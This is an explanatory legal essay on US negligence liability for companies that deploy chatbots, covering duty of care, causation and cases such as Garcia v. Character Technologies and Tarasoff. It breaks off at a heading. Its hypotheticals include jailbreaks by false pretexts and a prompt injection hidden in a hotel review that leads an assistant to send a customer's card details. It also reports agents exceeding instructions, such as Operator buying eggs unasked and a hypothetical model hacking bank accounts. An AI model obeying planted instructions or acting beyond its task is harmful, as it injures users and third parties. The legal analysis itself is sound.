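# Negligence and generative AI: what companies that deploy chatbots must do to prevent manipulation and misuse

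## The parties, the kinds of manipulation and the elements of negligence

Generative AI systems produce text, images or other material in response to a request. Companies offer them to the public as general assistants, companions, customer-service agents and shopping helpers, and try to keep them from giving dangerous help or abusing people. Some people try to get around those limits, out of curiosity, malice or desperation, and some succeed. If someone is hurt as a result, they may sue the company. In the United States, such a suit usually rests on tort law, the rules under which one person must compensate another for wrongful harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains that tort law is mostly state law and that judges have made most of it case by case. The rules can therefore differ from one state to the next.

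### The parties and the service

The developer is the company that trains the AI model. The deployer is the company that offers the public a service built on a model; some companies' documents call it the operator. OpenAI is both when someone uses ChatGPT, while an airline that uses another company's model to answer passengers' questions is only a deployer. The user is the person who talks to the service. An outsider is anyone else, such as someone who writes a web page that the service later reads, or a victim who never used the service.

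The model is a very large mathematical function. According to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, developers begin with more or less random numbers, called weights, and a training program adjusts these repeatedly until the model is good at predicting the next piece of a text. Further training then encourages useful replies and discourages others, such as advice on making weapons.

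The deployer builds a service around the model. It writes standing instructions, known as a system prompt, that set the model's role and limits. Whenever the user sends a message, the software typically joins the system prompt, the conversation so far, any documents it has fetched and the new message into one long text, which the model continues. Separate filters may check incoming messages and outgoing replies. An account system lets the deployer verify ages or identities, watch for suspicious use and block users. The developer can do much of this too if it keeps the model on its own servers. If it has published the weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall them, and a person with modest technical skill can train the safeguards out of a copy.

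People can steer such a system because everything in that long text affects the reply, and the model cannot always distinguish the deployer's instructions from a user's story or a sentence on a web page. No programmer wrote the rules that determine its answer to a given text, so engineers learn what a model will do largely by trying it. The effect of safety training can also weaken over a long conversation. Ramakrishnan quotes a December 2025 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, although the best-protected ones required longer and more sophisticated attacks.

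In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) raises the concern that AI systems act in ways their developers and deployers neither programmed nor could entirely foresee, which weakens the link between human intent and harm that tort law relies on. This concern is real but easy to overstate, because foreseeability in tort law concerns the general kind of harm. A deployer may know that some prompt will defeat its safeguards without knowing which one.

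### Four patterns of manipulation

Third-party manipulation occurs when someone other than the deployer deliberately steers an AI system into conduct the deployer meant to prevent. The best-known technique is the jailbreak, an input or series of inputs that gets a model to do what its safeguards were meant to stop. A jailbreak may be a single message or a primed dialogue, in which earlier turns, role-play or stored instructions lead the model to give harmful replies later. Four hypothetical cases cover most of the legal problems.

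- Pattern A, the sham novelist: a man tells a general-purpose chatbot that he is researching a novel and, over forty messages, gets it to explain a dangerous method of self-harm. He follows the explanation and suffers permanent injury.
- Pattern B, the sham consultant: a man tells the same chatbot that he tests building security for a living and gets it to plan a way into his former partner's apartment block. He goes in that night and assaults her.
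- Pattern C, the hotel review: a stranger hides in an online hotel review an instruction to send the reader's card details to an address the stranger controls. A customer's travel assistant reads the review while comparing hotels, obeys the instruction, and the stranger empties the customer's account.
- Pattern D, the forum's bot: members of an online forum spend an afternoon feeding insults and a private person's home address to a chatbot that posts publicly on a social network. By evening the bot is posting the address, with threats, to anyone who mentions her.

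The hidden text in the hotel review is a planted instruction, which engineers also call indirect prompt injection. The customer did nothing wrong and may never have seen the text. In the first two patterns, the user is the manipulator. In pattern A he is also the victim, so the company can argue that he was at fault, an argument it cannot make against the woman in pattern B.

Some harmful failures involve no manipulator. Ramakrishnan recounts how OpenAI's Operator, a system that carries out tasks on the web, spent $31 of a user's money on eggs in early 2025 without any instruction to buy them. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe a more serious hypothetical case, in which a user asks a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. They distinguish this from intentional misuse, such as a bad actor using a poorly protected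 system to build a computer worm. The company in the worm case can point to a wrongdoer whose actions came between its own conduct and the injury, but the company in the hacking case cannot.

A vulnerable user who drifts into harmful dialogue is harder to classify. Suppose a lonely woman talks to a companion chatbot every night about wanting to die, and its replies grow steadily more approving. Her earlier messages prime the later answers, but she never set out to defeat any safeguards, so her case does not belong in pattern A. However, a transcript may not show the user's intent. A distressed teenager who types "it's for a story" might be tricking the system or might half mean it, and the two sides in a lawsuit will probably read the line in opposite ways.

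### What the injured person must prove

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. Product liability is the liability of commercial sellers for injuries that defective products cause, and it is strict in some respects and based on fault in others. Ramakrishnan considers ordinary negligence the only one of the three that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, in part because courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Atkinson and Morrison (2024) counted the claims in 29 lawsuits against prominent generative AI companies and other entities. Negligence was among the seven most common.

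The plaintiff, the person who sues, must prove five elements. Some lists have four because they combine the two causal questions.

| Element | Question | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Did the company have a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming people in the plaintiff's position? | Judge |
| Breach | Did it take less care than a reasonable company would have taken in the circumstances? | Jury |
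| Factual cause | Would the harm have happened even without the breach? | Jury |
| Scope of liability, or proximate cause | Did the harm come from one of the risks that made the conduct careless? | Jury, unless only one answer is reasonable |
| Damage | Did the plaintiff suffer harm of a kind for which negligence law gives compensation? | Jury on the facts, judge on which kinds count |

The plaintiff must prove the facts behind every element by a preponderance of the evidence, which a Ninth Circuit jury instruction for federal trials defines as "more probably true than not true." The company must prove its own defences. One of these, comparative fault, bears directly on the sham novelist. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026), a model instruction for that state's juries, a company that proves the plaintiff's own negligence contributed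 to the harm pays less, in proportion to his share of responsibility. If the jury put the novelist's loss at $1 million and his share at 40 percent, he would recover $600,000.

*CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the Judicial Council of California's basic jury instruction on negligence, does not include the word "duty" because the judge has already dealt with that element. Jurors decide only whether the defendant was negligent, whether the plaintiff suffered harm, and whether the negligence was a substantial factor in causing it. Judge and jury may both consider foreseeability, however, because it can be relevant to duty, breach and scope of liability. In California, the judge considers whether a general category of careless conduct is likely enough to lead to this kind of harm, and the jury considers what the particular defendant should have anticipated.

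The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose Restatements summarise the common law, went further. Under its third Restatement of Torts, foreseeability plays no part in deciding whether a duty exists and is left to the jury. The Iowa Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009). A couple had left a dismantled trampoline unsecured in their yard, about 38 feet from a road. A storm blew the top of it onto the road, and a driver swerved and crashed. The trial judge thought the accident unforeseeable and dismissed the suit, holding among other things that the couple owed the driver no duty. The Supreme Court held that the ordinary duty of care applied and sent the case back for trial.

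Other states have refused to follow. Steenson (2023), in *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*, counts Delaware, Indiana and Kansas as express rejections. In Texas, a trial judge heard two days of evidence, including opposing experts, before ruling that an apartment complex owed no duty to a visitor whom robbers had attacked there. Justice Willett of the state's Supreme Court agreed that the visitor should lose but was troubled that the judge had in effect decided the jury's questions. A company that deploys a jailbroken chatbot can ask an Indiana judge to hold that it owed no duty because nobody could have expected the trick, but in Iowa it will ordinarily have to put that argument to a jury. The difference matters less in England, where judges almost always hear negligence cases without a jury.

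Factual cause often depends on what would have happened otherwise. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), conduct need not be the only cause of harm, but it does not count as a cause if the same harm would have occurred without it. The sham consultant's victim would have to answer the argument that the consultant could have found the same plan in a library, or would have broken in without one. The customer in the hotel case may struggle to learn what happened. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never discover that AI was involved.

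Scope of liability then excludes harms that the careless act caused but that did not arise from the risks that made it careless. The Restatement's illustration, which the Iowa Supreme Court repeats, is a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because the child might have shot someone, so he is not liable for the toe. A deployer that neglected its safeguards against planning violence would similarly have a good defense if the sham consultant had crashed his car while reading the chatbot's reply at the wheel. That defense would not cover an assault, because the risk of assault is what made neglecting the safeguards careless.

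### What an early ruling establishes

A civil case begins with a complaint, which gives the plaintiff's account of what happened. The company will often respond with a motion to dismiss, called a demurrer in California state courts. The judge then assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would make the company liable. Duty matters most at this point. Open Casebook's *Emotional and Economic Harm*, a chapter from an online teaching text, describes duty as an on/off gate that can end a case early even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true.

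If the case proceeds, the two sides enter discovery, in which they exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Either side may then seek summary judgment, which a judge grants only if the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. Any remaining claims go to trial, and the loser may appeal.

A company that loses a motion to dismiss has lost little legally. One judge has concluded that the plaintiff could win if she proves what she alleges, but she has not yet proved that the safeguards were poor or that better ones would have prevented the injury. A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and the judge may take a different view once the evidence is in. The practical loss is larger, because the plaintiff can seek chat logs and internal safety tests in discovery, and the prospect of a jury trial makes settling more expensive. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*,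 for instance, a federal trial court in Florida let the suit go forward in 2025, and the parties had agreed to settle by January 2026, without a verdict. The vast majority of viable tort claims end in settlement, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, and this slows the development of new law. With few final decisions to consult, lawyers must infer a good deal from preliminary rulings.

### Physical injury and other losses

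The kind of harm can decide a negligence case before the court considers the safeguards. Courts generally recognise a duty to take care not to injure people physically or damage their property. They are much less willing to recognise a duty to prevent purely economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from an injury to the plaintiff or damage to her property. A plaintiff can ordinarily claim hospital bills and lost wages after a physical injury. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, a New York case of 1931, accountants carelessly prepared an audit report, and a lender that relied on it could not recover its loss in negligence. Courts are reluctant partly because they fear liability with no natural limit. A false figure can cause financial losses to everyone who hears of it, whereas a car crash injures the people near the car.

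Purely emotional harm gets similar treatment. Courts allow recovery in limited situations, for example to someone who was in the zone of physical danger or who saw a close relative killed. Ramakrishnan argues that these rules leave a "remedial black hole" for AI. On his reading of orthodox doctrine, however careless the developer was, a child who suffers severe distress after a chatbot draws them into sexual conversation has no negligence claim, and neither does a consumer defrauded by a malfunctioning AI sales agent. He wants courts to recognise a duty to guard against releasing systems whose conduct would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. This would be a change in the law, which courts are free to reject.

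The injuries in patterns A and B are bodily, so this limit does not bar the plaintiffs' claims. The hotel customer has lost money. Her best option may be to sue the deployer under a contract, if she has one and its terms do not exclude the claim, because a contract is a recognised exception to the rule on economic loss. The woman whose address the forum's bot published has no contract with anyone involved. Unless somebody acts on the threats, her harm is fear and perhaps a damaged reputation, so she may do better suing for defamation or invasion of privacy than for negligence, though those torts have their own requirements.

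## Whether a company owes a duty to guard against misuse

Judges have made few rulings about chatbots, so lawyers for an injured person have to build the duty of care from general principles. The third Restatement of Torts supplies most of the material. The argument runs like this:

1. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty to take reasonable care (section 7).
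2. A company that offers the public a capable chatbot creates such a risk.
3. The risk includes harm that comes about through other people's foreseeable misconduct (section 19).
4. So the company owes a duty of reasonable care to the people whom misuse of its chatbot may physically injure.

A company that owes this duty wins if its precautions were reasonable, even if they did not stop every jailbreak. But it can no longer end the case before anyone examines those precautions.

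### The general duty

Some states do not start from a general duty. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, draws on a 2011 survey of cases from every US jurisdiction by the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi. Cardi found that nearly all courts considered foreseeability when deciding duty, and that most looked closely at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. Only a handful consistently asked whether the conduct had created some general range of risk. According to Abungu, Oregon courts now in effect presume foreseeability at the duty stage. Courts in Nebraska and Iowa presume a duty but let strong policy reasons displace it, while New York courts weigh the parties' relationship, the kind of harm and the context case by case.

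In the classic New York case, *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard accidentally made a package of fireworks fall and explode, injuring Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some way off. Judge Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty because she was outside the foreseeable zone of danger. This reasoning does not require a defendant to know who the victim is, since drivers owe care to pedestrians they cannot name. A deployer would therefore have a weak argument if it denied owing a duty to the victim in pattern B, the sham consultant's former partner, only because it had never heard of her.

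### Making a risk worse and failing to protect

Under section 37 of the Restatement, someone who has not created a risk has no duty to protect others from it unless a listed exception applies, such as a special relationship. A passer-by is not liable for failing to rescue a drowning stranger, for example, but hotels and schools have a duty to protect their guests and pupils. Whether a court applies section 7 or section 37 can therefore decide a case.

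The company will want to argue that it is like the passer-by, because at worst it failed to stop the sham consultant, who acted with malice, told the lie and went to the building himself. But lawyers can describe almost any careless act as an omission, so the Restatement's commentary looks at the defendant's conduct as a whole. A motorist who fails to brake has omitted to do something, but was also driving the car. By the same reasoning, a company that left out a filter did more than fail to act, because it also released the chatbot to the public.

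A deployer is in a worse position than a telephone company, which carries its callers' words, or a library, which lends books that other people wrote, because the deployer's own system writes the harmful words. In pattern B, the chatbot composed a new plan for a specific building at one man's request. This looks much more like creating a risk than failing to protect someone from it.

The company can argue that its chatbot made nothing worse because the consultant could have found the same information with a search engine. That argument is strong if he asked for a fact in any encyclopaedia, but weak if he received a tailored plan. Because it depends on evidence about a single conversation, it is a poor reason to deny a duty in every case. The company might also point out that chatbots prevent some injuries, for instance by directing distressed users to help. But a bus company that makes the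 roads safer by taking people out of their cars still owes a duty to the pedestrian in front of the bus. The benefits matter later, when a jury decides how much care was reasonable.

Some chatbot cases do belong under section 37. Suppose the consultant announces his plan, the chatbot refuses to help, and he attacks the woman anyway. The chatbot has not increased the danger, and her complaint is that nobody warned her or stopped him. She would need one of the exceptions, such as a duty based on what the company knew about that user.

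### Other people's misconduct

Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with someone else's misconduct or permits it. For example, a man who leaves his car running outside a bar may be careless towards a cyclist if a drunk person steals the car and runs the cyclist over.

Many people feel that the thief alone should be responsible for the harm, and that everyone else may assume others will obey the law. Courts give that view some weight when they decide whether the thief's act is a superseding cause. When they decide whether a duty exists, the argument is mostly about foreseeability, and AI companies have a weak case on that point. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that many experts in industry and universities warn of serious misuse, and that many of the companies acknowledge the possibility. A company that has trained its model to refuse requests for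 help with violence would struggle to argue that it did not foresee such requests.

A company might object that treating its safeguards as evidence that it foresaw misuse favours a competitor that never thought about the problem. But the competitor gains little, because the test is what a reasonable company would have anticipated, and the public warnings reached both companies. A more serious difficulty is that foreseeability is a flexible concept. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a judge who thinks liability unfair may simply call the injury unforeseeable.

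### Exceptions on grounds of policy

Section 7 also lets a judge rule that a class of defendants owes no duty, if a clearly stated principle or policy justifies the exception. The commentary to section 19 discusses this exception in relation to sellers of cars and guns. In *Schemel v. General Motors* (1967), a federal appeals court held that the carmaker owed no duty to a motorist injured by a speeding driver, although it had built a car that could go well over 100 miles an hour. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed the victims of illegal shootings no duty to market their guns more carefully. The court was concerned about the very large number of possible plaintiffs and the chain of distributors and dealers between a manufacturer and the shooter.

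An AI company can similarly argue that its chatbot has many lawful uses, that most users mean no harm, and that almost anyone could be a victim. But a gun maker has no contact with a gun after the sale, whereas a deployer's own software produces every reply and can refuse a request or block an account. *Hamilton* is a better precedent for a developer that has published its model's weights and can no longer control how people use them.

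Another worry, raised by Fathom, an AI governance organisation, is that negligence law leaves the standard of care to judges and juries without technical expertise, who set it only after someone has been hurt. The technology may have changed so much by the time of a verdict that companies learn little from the result about what to do next. This is a good reason for experts to write standards in advance but a weak one for abolishing the duty, because until those standards existed, injured people would have no claim and companies would have no legal incentive to take care. Fathom does not ask for a general exemption and thinks AI will be too widespread to receive one.

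### California's two questions

Policy exceptions are important in California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending. The state's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries that result from their lack of ordinary care. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the California Supreme Court listed the considerations that can justify an exception. Courts consider how foreseeable the harm was, how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered it, how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to it, and how morally blameworthy that conduct was. They also consider the prevention of future harm, the burden on the defendant and the community, and the availability and cost of insurance.

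*Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) clarified when these factors apply. Three athletes whose coach had sexually abused them when they were teenagers sued the sport's governing body and the US Olympic Committee. The court held that if a defendant did not create the danger, the plaintiff must first show a special relationship or another recognised source of a duty to protect. The *Rowland* factors may then limit that duty, but they cannot create one. The governing body had a special relationship with the coach and owed the athletes a duty, but the committee did not. If a plaintiff convinces a California judge that a chatbot created the danger, the company therefore owes her a duty unless it can justify an exception. Otherwise, she must first show a special relationship or another source of duty.

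The court sometimes grants exceptions. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a worker had allegedly caught COVID-19 through his employer's carelessness and infected his wife. The court accepted that her illness was foreseeable but held that employers owed no duty to workers' households, because the burden on businesses and the community would be too great. OpenAI could argue that a duty to everyone whom any ChatGPT user might harm would be just as hard to limit. The comparison is imperfect because an employer has no control over what happens in a worker's home, while OpenAI's systems process every message.

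A California court has allowed negligence claims over the design of online services to proceed. In the *Social Media Cases* (2023), the plaintiffs alleged that the companies' platforms had caused depression, self-harm and eating disorders. The Los Angeles County Superior Court held that the platforms were not products for the purposes of product liability, but that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged negligence.

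In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judge Stephen Murphy of the California Superior Court ordered at least nine suits against OpenAI to be coordinated on February 3, 2026, so a single trial judge may decide duty for all of them. In one of the suits, *Raine v. OpenAI*, a family blames ChatGPT for a teenager's suicide. In early 2026, Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reported that the *Raine* court had not yet resolved duty and that courts generally had not adopted a broad duty for AI companies. In November 2026, the families did not yet know whether the law could hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

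### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on a chatbot company's duty is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The ruling was on a motion to dismiss, so the judge took the following allegations as true.

Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas helped build a conversational model called LaMDA. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into the model's words. The two engineers left and founded Character Technologies, whose app, Character A.I., let people talk to artificial characters or design their own. The characters stammered and said "Uhm", and many insisted they were real people. The app was rated for ages twelve and over until August 2024.

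Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when he was fourteen. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, in romantic and sometimes sexual exchanges. He also talked to a character that presented itself as a licensed therapist. Within a couple of months he was addicted. He quit basketball and withdrew to his room, and his schoolwork suffered. A real therapist, who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. On February 23, 2024, his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked a character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen what she would say if he could come home to her right now. The chatbot's reply encouraged him to come, and moments later he took his own life. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google.

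The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell and so owed him no duty. Florida law does not ordinarily make one person responsible for another's suicide, although someone who takes custody of a person, as a hospital does, may assume a duty to prevent it. Garcia conceded that nobody had physical custody of her son and relied instead on the company's control over its app. Judge Anne Conway was not persuaded, noting that Garcia had cited no authority for that argument.

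The judge instead based the duty on foreseeable risk. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court had held that a duty arises whenever a human activity creates a general and foreseeable risk of harming others. A later Florida decision added that the defendant must be in a position to control the risk. Garcia repeatedly alleged in her complaint that the defendants knew about the dangers of Character A.I. On May 21, 2025, the judge concluded that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public and that they were able to control it. They therefore owed a duty to reduce the risk or to see that others took sufficient precautions. The judge also let product liability claims about the app's design proceed and declined, at that stage, to hold that its output was speech.

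This is Florida's version of the Restatement argument, and it succeeded even though the victim had harmed himself. But the discussion of duty takes up only about two pages of a 49-page order. The judge did not consider whether policy might justify an exception, or how specific the foreseeable risk had to be. Google's employees, for example, had warned about users reading too much into a model's words, which is a different risk from suicide. Sewell played along with characters that the company had designed for role-play rather than manipulating them, so the ruling does not directly address whether a deployer owes a duty when a user lies to get past its safeguards.

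In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman expected the defendants to contest the finding of duty again at summary judgment. The case settled by January 2026, before the court reached the merits, so no appeals court will review the order. A lawsuit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University may test the question again in Florida. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported that OpenAI asked a federal court in September 2026 to dismiss a woman's claim that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. The company argued that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

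### *Maynard v. Snapchat*

A Georgia case about a phone app is a better guide to deliberate misuse than *Garcia*. Snapchat's Speed Filter let users display their speed on a photo or video. Christal McGee was allegedly using it while driving at over 100 miles an hour when she hit Wentworth Maynard's car and badly injured him. Maynard and his wife sued Snapchat for negligent design, alleging that the company knew of similar crashes. The lower courts rejected the claim, and the Georgia Court of Appeals reasoned that a manufacturer has no duty to design against a third party's intentional and wrongful misuse of its product.

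In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), the Georgia Supreme Court reversed. It held that a manufacturer must use reasonable care in choosing among possible designs to reduce reasonably foreseeable risks, which can include risks from deliberate misuse. The court left the lower court to consider whether the design was a proximate cause of the crash.

Unlike *Garcia*, *Maynard* comes from a state's highest court and binds every other court in Georgia on questions of state law. It also concerned an innocent third party, like the woman in pattern B. A deployer would answer that the Georgia rule applies to manufacturers of products, and that a chatbot may not be a product. It could add that the Speed Filter allegedly tempted people to drive fast, whereas a general-purpose chatbot discourages misuse. That distinction helps to reconcile *Maynard* with *Schemel*, since nothing in General Motors' car rewarded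 the driver for speeding. It would be a weaker defense for a companion app trained to stay in character whatever the user says.

### Broad categories of foreseeable harm

In states that consider foreseeability at the duty stage, much depends on how broadly the judge describes the harm. In pattern A, it was obviously foreseeable that someone might trick a chatbot into helping with self-harm, but nobody could have predicted that a user pretending to be a novelist would extract this method over these forty messages.

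Abungu wants courts to decide in advance how broadly to describe the harm when they assess whether it was foreseeable. The proposal covers autonomous AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. Courts that now decide duty case by case would treat personal injury as foreseeable whenever it results from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). Courts that already presume a duty would let policy reasons override it only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to national security. In Abungu's example, a hospital's AI agent wrongly moves a cardiac patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. Under a case-by-case approach, the developer could win early by arguing that nobody could have anticipated this particular error. Under Abungu's rule, the case would go on to breach and proximate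 cause, where the developer could still show that it had taken reasonable care or that the specific harm was unforeseeable.

The justification is that developers chose to make their systems unpredictable. They chose large neural networks, which perform better, over simpler and more transparent methods such as decision trees, and Abungu thinks it unfair for them to use the resulting opacity as a defence. But a decision tree cannot hold an open-ended conversation, so for many services the only real alternative was not to offer them. The argument is also weaker against a deployer that only licensed someone else's model, although that company still chose what to connect the model to and who could use it.

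A critic may also object that if every personal injury from misuse counts as foreseeable, foreseeability no longer excludes anyone at the duty stage. The scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating make a related objection to removing foreseeability from duty altogether. They argue that it is unreasonable to demand precautions against something nobody can anticipate, and that liability is unlikely to lead anyone to take them. Abungu answers that juries would still consider foreseeability under breach and proximate cause, and that giving injured people access to a remedy is worthwhile even where it doesn't prevent injuries. He adds that a general duty might encourage developers to choose more transparent designs.

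This answers the fear of unlimited liability, but it largely implies that the duty test would not affect the outcome of these cases. The proposal amounts to applying the Restatement's approach to a single industry. A judge who finds it attractive might do better to adopt that approach for everyone, as Kentucky's highest court did in 2013. Abungu reports that Kentucky's judges had been too ready to grant defendants summary judgment when they decided foreseeability themselves.

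### Economic and emotional loss

Section 7 covers physical harm, and none of these arguments helps much when a plaintiff has suffered only financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan attributes this gap to tort law's use of mostly intentional torts to protect interests other than bodily safety and property, such as freedom from confinement or fraud. Those torts require deliberate wrongdoing. When an AI system deceives someone, its developer may have been careless but did not intend to deceive anyone.

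Ramakrishnan illustrates the point with a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. One escapes and makes plausible remarks about the markets, and a listener who acts on them loses money. The trader owes the listener no duty, even if the loss was foreseeable. Under existing doctrine, a developer whose chatbot defrauds people would likewise owe them no duty. Ramakrishnan adds that if a store's AI security system wrongly locked a shopper in, the shopper would have no negligence claim against a developer that had failed to test the system, because the common law mostly protects people only against intentional imprisonment.

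Extending the duty of care to all such losses would go too far. A general duty to avoid causing emotional distress might let users sue when a company retires a model they have grown attached to, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025. A general duty not to enable fraud might expose a programming teacher to a suit over a former student's crimes. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty avoids this overreach by taking its definition of the harm from intentional torts and criminal law. Developers would still be liable only for carelessness, and others in the supply chain might owe narrower duties.

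Several arguments support such a duty. Courts have created new torts, such as invasion of privacy, when the law lagged behind common moral opinion. They are also more willing to protect people from economic loss when one side depends heavily on the other's care. And many developers have promised governments that they will guard against this kind of behaviour. The last argument is the weakest, since, as Ramakrishnan accepts, a victim could rarely show that she had relied on such a promise. Legislators have at least found the borrowed definitions workable. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for instance, covers certain conduct by AI systems that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.

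The proposal would probably help the woman in pattern D, because a person who posted her address with threats would be committing a wrong. If she sued a deployer that had not developed the model, though, she might need to rely on one of the narrower duties. The proposal would do little for the hotel customer in pattern C. Her travel assistant obeyed a forged instruction, and a human assistant who was tricked in the same way would not be committing theft. The stranger stole the money, while the company was at fault only for ordinary carelessness with it, and the economic loss rule excludes liability for that.

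A court that borrows a standard also takes on its limits. In *Garcia*, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed the mother's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the conduct must be directed at the plaintiff or occur in her presence. A Florida judge who borrowed that standard might still reject a claim from a child who suffered only distress after a chatbot drew them into sexual conversation. Criminal law could be more useful to the child. The same order let the mother proceed with a claim that the defendants had violated a Florida statute against simulating sexual activity online for a viewer under sixteen, though the judge had received only cursory arguments about whether text messages could violate it.

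## What a company must do once it knows a user is dangerous

A company owes a general duty of care before anything has gone wrong, whoever its users are. Learning that a particular user is dangerous may create a further duty. Suppose that on Monday a filter flags the sham consultant's questions about his former partner's building, and an employee reads the transcript and finds it alarming. On Friday the consultant attacks his former partner. A jury could accept that the chatbot was as safe as anyone could reasonably have made it and still ask whether the company did enough after the employee read the transcript.

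The company could have closed his account, warned the woman or called the police. The law does not ordinarily require anyone to warn a stranger or call the police on her behalf, so her lawyers would need an exception. The plausible exceptions are a special relationship, negligent entrustment and a voluntary undertaking, and they do not all require a company to do the same thing. Negligent entrustment, for instance, can oblige a company to stop serving a user, but not to tell anyone about him.

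### A special relationship

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a University of California hospital that he meant to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

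In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim or calling the police. The therapist's relationship with the patient was enough to create a duty to a woman the therapist had never met. But the court held that the campus police had no duty to warn her, although they knew a psychologist thought the patient dangerous, because they had no such relationship with her or the patient. An AI company whose staff have read a user's threat will argue that it also lacks such a relationship with the user or the intended victim, and so has no duty to warn.

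Later law has narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in the neighbourhood, and he did so within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not threatened an identifiable child. A California statute now limits therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police. Some courts have refused to follow *Tarasoff* at all, including a Florida appeals court in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991) and the Texas Supreme Court in *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999).

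The comparison with a therapist is partly justified because people confide in chatbots. The company can also keep a complete transcript, which few therapists have, and end the relationship in seconds. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, the governing body's power over its coaches helped establish a special relationship with the coach who abused the athletes. A deployer can similarly exclude users, but exclusion from a chatbot controls much less of a user's life, and he can open another account or go to a competitor.

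The number of users is a greater obstacle to finding a duty. In *Regents v. Superior Court* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that a university must take care to protect students from foreseeable violence in the classroom. It explained that special relationships typically involve dependence on one side and control on the other, and that they create duties to a limited community, not the public at large. A service with hundreds of millions of users is hard to describe as a limited community. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the Ninth Circuit declined to find that a discussion website owed a duty to a user who had arranged a fatal drug purchase through it. A company that deploys a general-purpose assistant probably owes no duty under *Tarasoff*. A company that sells an app as a source of therapy has a much weaker argument against a duty, because it has invited the kind of dependence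 that supports a special relationship.

### Negligent entrustment

A person who supplies something to someone they know is likely to use it dangerously can be liable for the resulting injuries. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a man who had been drinking heavily bought a rifle at a Kmart and shot his former girlfriend, leaving her paralysed. The Florida Supreme Court held that a shop can be liable for selling a gun to a buyer it knows, or should know, is drunk.

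A Missouri case is even closer to the situation of a chatbot company that has received a warning. A mother called a gun shop and begged the staff not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. Two days later the shop sold her one, and within hours the daughter had shot and killed her father. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), the Missouri Supreme Court allowed the mother's claim for negligent entrustment to go ahead.

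If a shop learns the day after selling a gun that the buyer is dangerous, it is usually too late to refuse the sale. A chatbot deployer supplies its service again with every reply, so it can act on what it has learned since the last one. A negligence claim is therefore stronger against a deployer than against most sellers.

OpenAI can reply that the traditional rule covers physical things, such as cars and guns, and that a chatbot is a service. The plaintiff may be able to rely instead on a neighbouring rule, section 308 of the second Restatement of Torts, which covers permitting someone to use "a thing" or engage in "an activity" under the defendant's control. Using ChatGPT on OpenAI's servers fits those words fairly well. The plaintiff must still connect her injury to the use of the chatbot. If the sham consultant had used it only to translate recipes, a company that failed to block him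 would not be liable for the assault, even if it knew he was dangerous.

### A voluntary undertaking

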